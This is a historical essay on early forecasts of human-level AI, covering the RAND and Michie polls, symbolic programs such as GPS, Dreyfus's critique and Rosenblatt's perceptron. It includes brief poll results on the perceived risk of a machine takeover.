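The panel's forecasts were good for machines that only had to find and copy text or run a train on a closed track, but poor when machines had to understand language or cope with an ordinary house or street. Its members took these forecasts seriously. Almost all considered unemployment caused by automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval.

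*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short look back for RAND, counts automated translation among the predictions that came true, but it came about four decades after the date the panel predicted. Scoring a forecast without its date tests only whether the forecasters knew what was possible, which is a much easier test to pass.

The IQ item is the closest to general intelligence, and its history shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. The panel's second questionnaire asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never", so at least a quarter of the replies said it would never happen. Gordon and Helmer then replaced the question with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The upper quartile for the new question was 2025,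 and the median was 1995.

In the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. They also relayed one argument for an early date, that researchers would solve general pattern recognition within 20 years. The median moved forward to 1990, and half the answers now fell between 1984 and 2000.

It is hard to tell whether the panel had been persuaded, because its membership kept changing. Fifteen people replied in the third round and 19 in the fourth. Of all participants in the automation panel, 42% answered only one questionnaire and 15% answered all four. Gordon and Helmer listed this turnover among the weaknesses of their experiment, along with ambiguous questions and members who answered outside their expertise.

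Panel members also named the year by which they were 90% confident a development would happen. Across the science, automation and space panels, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. At that ratio, a median of 1990 for the IQ machine implies 90% confidence by about 2011, and no machine met the panel's description by then either. Language models of the 2020s can take printed IQ tests, but it is hard to say when one first met the description, because many test questions appear in the models' training text and test designers set the scoring scale by comparing people with one another.

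The outside participants who agreed to be named in Gordon and Helmer's study include the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but none of the founders of AI. The study is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers, but better evidence that high hopes for automation were common among technically educated people at the time. That would make the founders' optimism less unusual than it now looks. One participant noticed a feeling among scientists that "hardly anything is beyond us", and contrasted it with humanists' gloom about the future.

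### Michie's 1972 poll

By the early 1970s AI researchers had seen some of these hopes fail, above all in translation. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Donald Michie (1973) of the University of Edinburgh, one of Britain's leading AI researchers, called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". The projects had assumed that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject.

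Michie took an example from Terry Winograd, who had written a program at MIT that held conversations in English. In the example, city councilmen refused to give some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". A reader assumes that "they" means the councilmen, but would assume it meant the women if the sentence ended "because they advocated revolution". French has different pronouns for the two groups, so a program translating the sentence into French has to choose between them. Grammar does not settle the choice, so the program needs some knowledge of councils, demonstrations and politics, and the next sentence may require knowledge of something else.

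Researchers had learned a similar lesson from robotics. Michie pointed out that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and using their hands, because they have practised for most of their waking lives. People therefore assume that these tasks are simple, and he thought that some time spent on robotics research would quickly correct the mistake.

In the same article, Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. For one question, they estimated how many years it would be before a computing system showed adult human-level intelligence. They seem to have had only five answers to choose from, the last three being 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The shares below are rounded.

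| Expected wait | Share of answers | When the answer ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | No deadline |

About a quarter of the respondents had been proved wrong by 1992, and nearly three-fifths by the end of 2022. The language models of 2022 could converse on almost any subject, but they could not do everything an adult mind can. The other two-fifths correctly expected this to take more than 50 years, but their answer covered everything from 2023 to never, so being right is little evidence that they had a good idea of the date.

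Almost nothing is known about how the poll was conducted. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a project that studies AI forecasts, notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. He did not report how the organisers chose the 67 people or how many others declined to answer. The summary also claims that almost all the participants expected to wait more than 20 years, which conflicts with its own description of the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The three-way division is more reliable because it agrees with the percentages.

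The poll didn't ask for probabilities either. A respondent who chose 50 years may have thought the machine as likely as not by then, or nearly certain, so two people with identical beliefs could have given different answers. RAND had avoided this problem eight years earlier by using separate dates for 50% and 90% confidence.

Michie did not treat the results as more than a record of opinion. He wrote that there was no objective basis yet for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop. His own expectations were hopeful but limited. He had drawn up seven abilities that a minimal working model of an intelligent system should have:

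- forming an internal picture of its surroundings;
- using the picture to plan;
- looking for the information it needs while carrying out a plan;
- recovering when a plan goes wrong;
- coping with complicated and untidy surroundings;
- accepting new goals and finding its own way to reach them;
- learning general lessons from its successes and failures.

The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back scored clearly on only the third of the seven. Its programmers had written a routine for every likely situation, and a few equations described its world completely. Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

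By 1973 each of the seven abilities existed in some experimental program, and Michie thought that complete models "at the most primitive level" were not very far off. He left open how long it would take to get from there to near-human performance. He also thought the last ability, learning general lessons from experience, was the most important and the least understood. A researcher who agreed with him on all this could reasonably have chosen any of the poll's three main answers.

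### Was a median of 50 years optimistic?

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) uses the 1972 poll to argue against the idea that AI researchers have always expected success in 20 years. The median answer was 50 years. Almost all later surveys up to 2015 had medians of 30 to 40 years, so the researchers of 1972 appeared to expect a longer wait than their successors. Grace also pointed out that almost three-quarters of their answers had not yet been shown to be wrong by 2015.

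Katja Grace also argued that the poll should count for more than the famous quotations. The poll had 63 respondents, while a collection of forecasts assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, included only 11 other predictions from before 1980. (Michie gave the poll's total as 67, so four people may have skipped the question.) The 11 were mostly public statements, and people who make public statements about AI tend to be more optimistic than those who do not. Grace reasoned that if the poll and the famous quotations disagree, the people quoted are the outliers.

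The researchers of 1972 were probably no more optimistic than later ones, but the poll cannot show that they were less optimistic. As Grace noted, the answers were coarse, and someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have had to round up to 50. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, half of all respondents expected the machine within about 42 years, or by 2014. That wait is near the top of the range in later surveys rather than well above it.

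The poll also came too late to settle what the field believed when Simon and Minsky made their boldest forecasts. It was taken 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop, when machine translation had already failed and Simon and Newell's deadline for a computer to become chess champion had passed. Grace acknowledged that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, but argued that they did not stay that way for long.

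In 1972, more than a quarter of the respondents still expected machines to reach adult human intelligence by 1992, at least as early as Minsky's 1967 forecast implied. Nearly three-fifths expected it within 50 years. The founders who predicted the earliest dates were on the optimistic side of a broad range of opinion, and histories that quote only them leave out the larger group who expected it to take longer.

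It is uncertain how large that group was across the whole field, because most people who worked on AI before 1980 left no forecast. Grace also found that the same collection had apparently counted Michie's poll twice, so there is even less evidence than the collection suggests. The poll was listed the second time as a separate early survey by Oscar Firschein and Stephen Coles, who had reprinted the results in a paper of their own.

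### The 1973 Delphi study of AI products

Firschein and Coles also worked on a separate forecast that did question AI specialists, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). The team came from two Californian laboratories, Lockheed in Palo Alto and the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park. They divided AI into areas and imagined products that might result from progress in each. They then ran a Delphi study in which experts in the field estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially. The experts also judged whether the products' possible uses and consequences were likely and desirable.

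This design improved on RAND's in two ways. The panelists knew the research, and separate dates for prototypes and sales kept a laboratory success from counting as a change in ordinary life. The RAND study's translation and robot items had blurred this distinction, which matters because a demonstration and "widespread use" can be decades apart.

However, the product dates are not forecasts of human-level intelligence, because an expert could expect every product on such a list to reach the shops and still think that human-level intelligence was centuries away. Firschein and colleagues described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They justified their study by the growing influence of ordinary computer applications, which they thought society needed to understand long before machines could think like people.

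### The risk of a takeover

Michie's poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people skipped the question, and people who worried about the risk may have been more likely to answer.

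The answers are compatible with the long waits the same people expected, because the question concerned an "ultimate" takeover. A respondent could think human-level machines were more than 50 years away and still regard the risk as substantial. Most respondents nevertheless thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

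From 11 to 15 June 1972, a working party met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy to consider what intelligent machines might do to society. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had also paid for the Dartmouth workshop, sponsored the meeting. The members started from the industrial control systems and databases of their day, not from a machine that outwitted its makers. They considered how these systems and databases might grow into networks that ran a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals.

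The working party thought ordinary computing would be enough to build most of such a network. It expected the ability to plan and make decisions to come later, as a by-product of AI research for space and ocean robots. It saw a danger that people in cities would come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. As possible safeguards, the working party suggested procedures for auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and software to teach people how to use intelligent systems.

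It also predicted benefits. Mass production had made goods uniform, and intelligent factories might bring back the variety of handmade ones. Computers might help artists and architects, allow hobbyists to build their own houses or publish their own writing, and teach new skills to older people as well as the young.

The working party only got as far as outlining topics and collecting documents. Michie described this as an early stage of a study that would take several years, and he expected technical developments in the meantime to give it a firmer basis. The members could list safeguards but not yet design them, because the systems that would need them did not exist. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to Michie's poll expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years, so waiting a few years may have seemed likely to do little harm.

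## Why did symbolic researchers think their programs led to general intelligence?

Symbolic researchers generalised from a handful of programs that worked. The programs proved theorems and solved puzzles by searching through arrangements of symbols, and people who talked aloud while solving the same problems seemed to do something similar. Since the method did not depend on the subject, researchers expected better rules of thumb and more knowledge to extend it to everything else a mind can do. But a person had prepared each problem by deciding which facts mattered, and nobody knew how to program that step.

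### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and Shaw tested the Logic Theorist on 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for an established result of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. It could also substitute new terms into a known theorem or join two implications into one. Rules of thumb guided its choice among these steps.

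The program proved 38 of the 52. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared this result with that of a program by the logician Hao Wang, which proved all 52 in less than five minutes without any rules of thumb. But Wang's approach relied on a mechanical procedure that can settle every question in this simple part of logic. Most problems people think about have no such procedure, so Newell, Simon and Shaw had reason to be more interested in a method that sometimes failed but might work elsewhere.

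They expected it to work elsewhere. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, they said they had devised the Logic Theorist to learn how people can solve difficult problems such as proving theorems, discovering scientific laws from data, playing chess and understanding English prose. By 1961 Simon believed that rules of thumb were at the core of human problem solving, and that "intuition" and "judgment" were beginning to seem less mysterious.

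### The General Problem Solver

In their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS) of the late 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon separated the problem-solving method from the subject matter. A user described a problem as a set of objects, the operators that could change them, and the ways the objects could differ. The rest of the program stayed the same from one problem to the next. The problems it solved included a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank.

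GPS used a procedure called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the most important difference.
2. Choose an operator that would reduce the difference.
3. If the operator will not work yet, set the subgoal of reaching a state where it will, and return to step 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three disks of different sizes sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to peg C, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

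The most important difference is that the large disk is on A instead of C. The operator "move the large disk to C" would remove this difference, but the other two disks are in the way, so the first subgoal is to get them both to B. This requires moving the medium disk to B, but the small disk is on top of it. The next subgoal is to move the small disk to C, which the program can do immediately.

| Move | What it achieves |
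|---|---|
| 1. Small disk to C | Frees the medium disk |
| 2. Medium disk to B | Takes the medium disk off the large one |
| 3. Small disk to B | Clears C |
| 4. Large disk to C | Removes the most important difference |
| 5. Small disk to A | Frees the medium disk again |
| 6. Medium disk to C | Removes the next difference |
| 7. Small disk to C | Reaches the goal |

The method finds the shortest possible solution, seven moves, without a wrong move, but only because someone has specified that the large disk matters most. A solver that placed the small disk first, then the medium one and then the large one would keep undoing its own work and take eleven moves.

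Newell and Simon also presented GPS as a theory of human thought. They asked people to talk aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the program's steps. In one case they found that GPS explained everything the subject did, with "five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". For example, the subject seemed to apply two forms of a rule together, while GPS dealt with them one at a time. The subject also went back and corrected an earlier step, which GPS could not do. Newell and Simon nevertheless concluded that a finite set of laws could explain the free behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person, though an incomplete match on one kind of puzzle was limited evidence for such a broad claim.

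### Chess and the physical symbol system hypothesis

Chess seemed the best test of the idea that intelligence is search. The game has exact rules and a clear winner, but no known formula for winning, so a good player has to plan and judge. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. They described playing chess as, in essence, "search in a space of exponentially growing possibilities".

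A typical chess program looked ahead as many moves as it had time for and scored each position it reached, using features such as which side had more pieces. It then worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose the move with the best score for their own side. Michie credits this idea to Turing and Shannon, who had it independently. It worked in practice, but Michie points out that nobody had formally proved that a rough score several moves ahead was a better guide than a rough score for the next position.

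Early chess programs played poorly. A program at Los Alamos beat a beginner in 1956, but on a reduced six-by-six board. In October 1960, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon gave their most general account of why such programs might lead to intelligence. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols (physical patterns that can stand for things), combines them into expressions, and has processes for creating, changing and copying those expressions. They hypothesised that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that a large enough system of this kind can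 be organised to show general intelligence.

In a later essay, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that the "rallying cry" of the symbolic school was the idea that minds and computers are both physical symbol systems. They traced this idea to 1955, when Newell and Simon had concluded that strings of bits could represent features of the real world, not just numbers.

The hypothesis is about whether machine intelligence is possible and how to achieve it, but it doesn't include a date. A system may have sufficient means for intelligence long before anyone knows how to organise it. The programs of the time supported the hypothesis only for tasks such as logic and puzzles, so researchers needed a further assumption to conclude that these programs would lead to general intelligence.

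Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman stated this assumption in the introduction to their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. They placed existing programs at the low end of a continuum of intelligence that led up to human ability, and wrote that nobody had produced evidence or an argument for an insurmountable hurdle along the way. On this view, every improved program is progress toward the human level. But if intelligence consists of several different abilities, a program can keep improving at one of them without getting closer to the others.

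### McCarthy's common-sense programme

John McCarthy started with what a machine would need to know. In his 1958 paper "Programs with Common Sense", he proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store everyday facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce what to do from them. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. Given the locations of the desk, the car and the airport, and rules about when walking and driving are possible, the program should deduce that he ought to walk to his car and drive. Someone could improve the program's behaviour just by telling it another fact, without rewriting it.

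McCarthy and Patrick Hayes later divided the problem into two parts, a division Michie adopted. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution follows from the stored facts. The heuristic part is to find the solution and decide what to do. In chess the first part is easy, since the rules fit on a page, and nearly all the difficulty is in the second. For an ordinary errand both parts are hard, because nobody can easily write down everything a person knows about stairs, doors and shops.

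Michie hoped to combine seven abilities in what he called an integrated cognitive system, and he wrote in 1973 that each existed in some experimental program. He had in mind systems such as STRIPS, at the Stanford Research Institute, which planned how a robot should push boxes between rooms, could recover when a plan went wrong, and saved successful plans for reuse. Another was a mechanical arm at Stanford University that could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket, and six screws, working by touch alone.

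These programs stored knowledge in different ways, which made them hard to combine. Formal logic could express almost anything but was slow to search and update. Simple lists of values were quick to use but could not easily describe complicated relations. The seven abilities, spread across different programs, were therefore weaker evidence for general intelligence than they might seem.

### The combinatorial explosion

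Michie called the combinatorial explosion the natural enemy of the AI researcher. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. To look ten moves ahead, five by each player, a program that tries everything has to consider:

35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions, or about 2.8 thousand million million.

At a million positions a second, this would take about 87 years. Looking one more move ahead for each player would multiply the time by 35 × 35, or 1,225, to more than 100,000 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about one more move ahead for each player in the same time.

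In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply to Dreyfus, Minsky's MIT colleague Seymour Papert (1968) took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position and seven in a checkers position. Ten moves of checkers therefore produce about 282 million positions (7¹⁰), which a program could check in under five minutes at a million a second. The smaller number of moves in checkers helps explain why Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion while chess programs were still losing to novices.

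Rules of thumb make the numbers manageable. A program that considers only the three most promising moves at each turn examines just 59,049 positions at a depth of ten. But it may discard the winning move, particularly if that move looks bad at first, like giving up the queen. In 1955 Newell suggested that a chess program should occasionally search at random for queen sacrifices. Dreyfus objected that a good player looks for a sacrifice when the position calls for one, and nobody had found a rule for recognizing such positions.

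### Knowledge in place of search

Michie used an example from McCarthy to show how a single fact can replace an enormous search. A checkerboard with two opposite corner squares removed has 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover it. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces a combinatorial explosion, and on a larger board the search becomes hopeless.

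A person can solve the problem by thinking about the colours. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners are the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The dominoes cannot cover it, and the same argument works for an ordinary board of any even size. But the problem is stated only in terms of squares and dominoes, so the solver has to see that the colours matter. Michie wrote that no program could yet invent a helpful representation of this kind.

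If a person supplies the knowledge, a program can make good use of it. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum developed with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, identified organic compounds from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures their masses. The program used chemical theory and the measurements to build up a list of structures that had to appear in the molecule and another of structures that could not. It could then abandon whole branches of the search. Michie gave figures for 15 compounds, including these four:

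| Compound | Structures possible from the formula | Left after using the mass spectrum | Left after adding data on methyl groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-Decyl thiol | 989 | 211 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl ether | 151,375 | 780 | 21 |
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

DENDRAL did better than chemists with doctorates on some classes of compound. Its success was strong evidence for putting knowledge into programs, a principle that expert systems later applied commercially. But it was weaker evidence that such programs would lead to general intelligence, because DENDRAL's knowledge of chemistry would not help it play chess or follow a conversation. A general machine would need comparable knowledge of every subject, or a way to acquire it.

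### The frame problem

Writing the knowledge down turned out to be hard even for a tiny world. Michie described a problem devised by his colleague Robin Popplestone, in which a blind robot is in a world with only two places, "here" and "there". The robot can go to either place, pick up a random object from the place where it is, and let go of what it is holding. At the start, everything at "here" is red. The robot has to get a red object to "there".

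A person sees the answer at once: let go of anything you are holding, go to "here", pick something up and go to "there". To deduce this, the program needs rules about the world, for example that the robot and anything it holds are always in the same place, and that no object can be in two places at once. It also needs rules about what each action does. Michie gave three for letting go:

- after the robot lets go, it is not holding anything;
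- an object that was at a place before the robot let go is still there;
- an object that was not at a place before the robot let go is still not there.

The first rule describes a change, while the other two only state that letting go of something leaves every object where it was. Researchers call such statements frame axioms. Without them, a program that relies on strict deduction cannot conclude that the red objects are still at "here" after the robot opens its hand. The difficulty of dealing with all of these axioms is called the frame problem.

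The number of frame axioms can grow with the number of actions multiplied by the number of kinds of fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 kinds of fact, a programmer might need to write up to 100,000 statements, most of them just to specify that an action does not change a fact. Michie reported that frame axioms made automatic deduction unmanageable even in Popplestone's toy world.

STRIPS avoided most of the problem by listing what each action changed and assuming everything else stayed the same. This works as long as the list is complete. If a robot carries a box to another room, the box's contents move too, and the programmer has to anticipate that. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter found a compact way to write the rules for many such cases, but a person still had to decide what each action could affect.

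### The common-sense problem

The real world also contains far more facts than Popplestone's world of two places. Winograd's sentences about the councilmen and the women show that a reader may need to know about politics to tell who "they" refers to. Michie concluded that a program able to interpret any texts would need to know whatever their writers knew.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, had reached a similar conclusion by 1960 with an even simpler example, which Dreyfus quotes. A boy called John finally finds the toy box he has been looking for: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He dismissed the idea of giving a translation program a universal encyclopedia because, he argued, the number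 of facts people know is in a sense infinite.

The argument holds even if the store of facts is large but finite, because a program still has to find the one about the sizes of pens without first checking all the facts about ink, farms and swans. Adding facts makes this search harder unless the program can already tell which ones are relevant. The common-sense problem therefore brings back the combinatorial explosion that knowledge was supposed to prevent.

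### Dreyfus's critique

Hubert Dreyfus combined these difficulties into the best-known attack on symbolic AI. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation recruited him through his brother Stuart as a philosophical consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's programme. He gave a talk at RAND in August 1964 and published his paper in 1965.

He began with the record of game playing, problem solving and translation, where he found that quick success on easy tasks had led to confident forecasts and then to stagnation. Translation was his clearest case. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and some of its leading researchers no longer expected fully automatic, high-quality translation. He thought pattern recognition had stalled too, although it had no easy early successes.

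Dreyfus then argued that people avoid the searches that were defeating the programs. He named three abilities that make this possible.

The first was fringe consciousness, or awareness of things outside the centre of attention. In a transcript Newell and Simon had published, a chess player begins by noticing that an opponent's rook is undefended and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus thought a general sense of the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook. In his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, he added evidence from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Grandmasters considered only two to four first moves in a position and looked at most six or seven moves ahead, no more than weaker experts did, but they were better at seeing what mattered.

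The second ability was telling the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had added a planning method to their program for solving logic problems. They divided twelve rules of logic into eight that made large changes to an expression and four that made small ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the small changes, then used the solution as a plan for the full problem. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the rules themselves, which was the part that required insight. If they wrote another program to sort the rules, it would also need a way to identify what was essential.

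The third was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means something very different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, for whom it might mean a mile away. People make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus believed that a digital computer had to resolve every ambiguity in advance, and that this was impossible because the meaning of each word depended on the others.

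Researchers had assumed that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps, whether or not people are aware of them. Dreyfus found no good evidence for this. He accepted that the brain is a physical system and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it, but he thought nobody could do this in practice. He was therefore criticizing a particular method and did not deny that intelligent machines were possible, though he expected them to need an entirely different kind of computer.

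Dreyfus also attacked the idea of a continuum. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and he answered that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. This mistake is the first-step fallacy, a name Dreyfus did not use in 1965 but was using by 2012, when he credited it to Bar-Hillel. Bar-Hillel had already described the mistake in machine translation, where researchers solved many problems quickly and thought they were almost finished, not realising they had solved the easy ones.

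The objection is sound, because success on a simple problem is evidence about a harder one only if the two are difficult for similar reasons. But Dreyfus went further and concluded from a few years of slow progress that "the boundary is near". A few slow years do not show that one method has reached its limit, much less that every method for digital computers has.

### The replies

Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously, according to Brey. Papert's draft reply of January 1968 is much longer than most rebuttals and often abusive, but it contains several good arguments.

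Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. This was a fair reading of the sentence, but he had also used the weakness of those programs as evidence that the boundary of what programs could do was near. Papert pointed out that if Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable, and if it did not, the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players.

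Papert also accused Dreyfus of comparing computers with an impossibly good human. Dreyfus had used betting on horses as an example of a task whose relevant facts can't all be listed, because a horse might be allergic to goldenrod or its jockey might have quarrelled with the owner. A machine that ignored such possibilities would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people overlook relevant facts too, so overlooking them was no reason to call a machine unintelligent.

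His most important objection was that Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the tiny machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also objected that Dreyfus had treated the failure of one procedure as if it showed that no procedure could succeed.

Other researchers could answer that they were not trying to copy people. Minsky, quoted in a New York Review of Books review of Dreyfus's 1972 book, described AI as an attempt to build intelligent machines without any prejudice toward making them simple, biological or humanlike. On this view, if a machine can play chess well by searching millions of positions, it does not matter that grandmasters consider only a few. Dreyfus had conceded in 1965 that his evidence about human thought did not rule out machines achieving intelligence in a different way.

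None of these replies explained how a program could pick out the relevant facts in an unfamiliar situation. Newell himself had written in 1962 that most of the problems of organising programs such as GPS remained at least partly unsolved. Papert rightly complained that Dreyfus had collected real technical difficulties of this kind and exaggerated them by declaring them permanent.

### Dreyfus's claims and later systems

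Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each. This makes his claims easier to check than most philosophical objections to AI.

| Area and examples | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning: learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Achieved before he wrote |
| Activities without exact rules: riddles, natural language, varied and distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers | Digital computers do all of these, though they make mistakes |
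| Simple formal problems: noughts and crosses, checkers, proofs that a mechanical procedure can find | Programmable | Achieved; in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw |
| Complex formal problems: chess, go, proofs that no general procedure can find | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and the top-ranked go player in 2017 |

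Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. They could not translate well, recognise ordinary objects or decide for themselves what mattered in a problem, and he explained these failures better than the researchers who expected to overcome them within a few years. He was also right that people and computers could usefully work together. He thought a chess player who could hand detailed calculation to a machine would be a formidable opponent, and Garry Kasparov played the first major match of this kind in 1998.

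The limits Dreyfus set for digital computers have not held. IBM's Deep Blue won at chess by examining about 200 million positions a second, the kind of counting that Dreyfus thought would not be enough. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned chess by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million. AlphaZero, which also ran on digital hardware, had learned which moves deserved attention, and this is roughly what Dreyfus meant by seeing what matters.

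Language was a more serious test of his argument. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a set of sentence pairs like Winograd's as a test of common sense. By 2019 the best language models were choosing the right meaning about 90% of the time. That score overstates their common sense, because some of the sentences contain clues that a model can use without understanding the situation, and famous examples appear in the models' training text. But the language models of 2026 handle new ambiguous sentences well enough to translate and hold long conversations, so Bar-Hillel was wrong to claim that no imaginable program could find the right meaning of "pen".

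These models, however, learned from examples, using the networks of the rival connectionist school. Nobody gave them a complete list of facts about pens or rules for deciding which facts were relevant, as the method Dreyfus had criticised would have required. Dreyfus had quoted Shannon's suggestion that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose natural operation was in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Both men expected these tasks to require a new kind of machine, but ordinary digital computers could do them with a different kind of program.

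The answer to Papert's question about larger computers therefore depends on the task. In chess, a much faster machine could reach the world championship with an improved version of the search that Turing and Shannon had proposed. Machine translation, however, remained poor through decades of faster computers and longer lists of rules, and improved greatly only after researchers changed the method.

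## What did connectionist researchers expect of neural networks?

Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, and the researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s wrote mainly about explaining the brain and building machines that recognise patterns. In their main works they gave no date for human-level machine intelligence. The US Navy and newspapers made the most extravagant promises in 1958. Both generations of researchers worked with tiny networks, and there is little sign that either expected networks millions of times larger to become general-purpose systems.

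### The perceptron

Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to know how a brain could store what it learns in the connections between its cells, without keeping a coded copy of each thing it has seen. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he assumed that the most important wiring was largely random at birth and that experience then changed it.

A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light, like the cells of a retina. Each association unit receives signals from some of the sensory units, often chosen at random, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from the association units and give the machine's answer. In the basic model, training changes only the weights of the connections to the response units.

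The best-known training method changes these weights only after a mistake. In modern notation:

new weight = old weight + r × (desired response − actual response) × signal

A response or signal is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and r is a small number that sets the size of each correction. Suppose two association units are on, with weights of −0.4 and 0.1, and the response unit switches on only if the sum of their weights is above zero. The sum is −0.3, so the response unit stays off. If it should have been on, a correction with r = 0.2 raises the weights to −0.2 and 0.3. The sum is now 0.1, so the response unit switches on.

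In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) proved that if some set of weights classifies every picture correctly, error correction will find such a set in a finite number of steps. The starting weights and the order of the pictures do not matter, as long as every picture keeps reappearing.

Rosenblatt's colleagues built the Mark I, a machine with 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Electric motors adjusted its weights. It learned to identify eight block letters in different positions, and all 26 letters if each always appeared in the same place. Five response units were enough for the alphabet because five on-or-off outputs allow 32 combinations.

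Rosenblatt reported that this was about the limit of the machine. When the team tried to teach it the alphabet in two typefaces at once, it never got more than about 85% right. Moving a letter from its usual place was also likely to make it fail.

### What the Navy announced and what Rosenblatt wrote

The Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, announced it at a press event in Washington in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. The New York Times reported that the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 learned only to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. It did not have to recognise that the object was a square.

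Rosenblatt took part in the event, and some of the predictions were his. According to a second New York Times article, he claimed that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. He was also reported as saying that instant speech translation was only one further step away, though a difficult one. In 1959 he wrote that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas.

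In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt complained that the popular press had treated the announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". One Oklahoma headline called the machine a Frankenstein monster. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at the Office of Naval Research, later said the office welcomed the publicity because a government agency has to show the public what it is doing.

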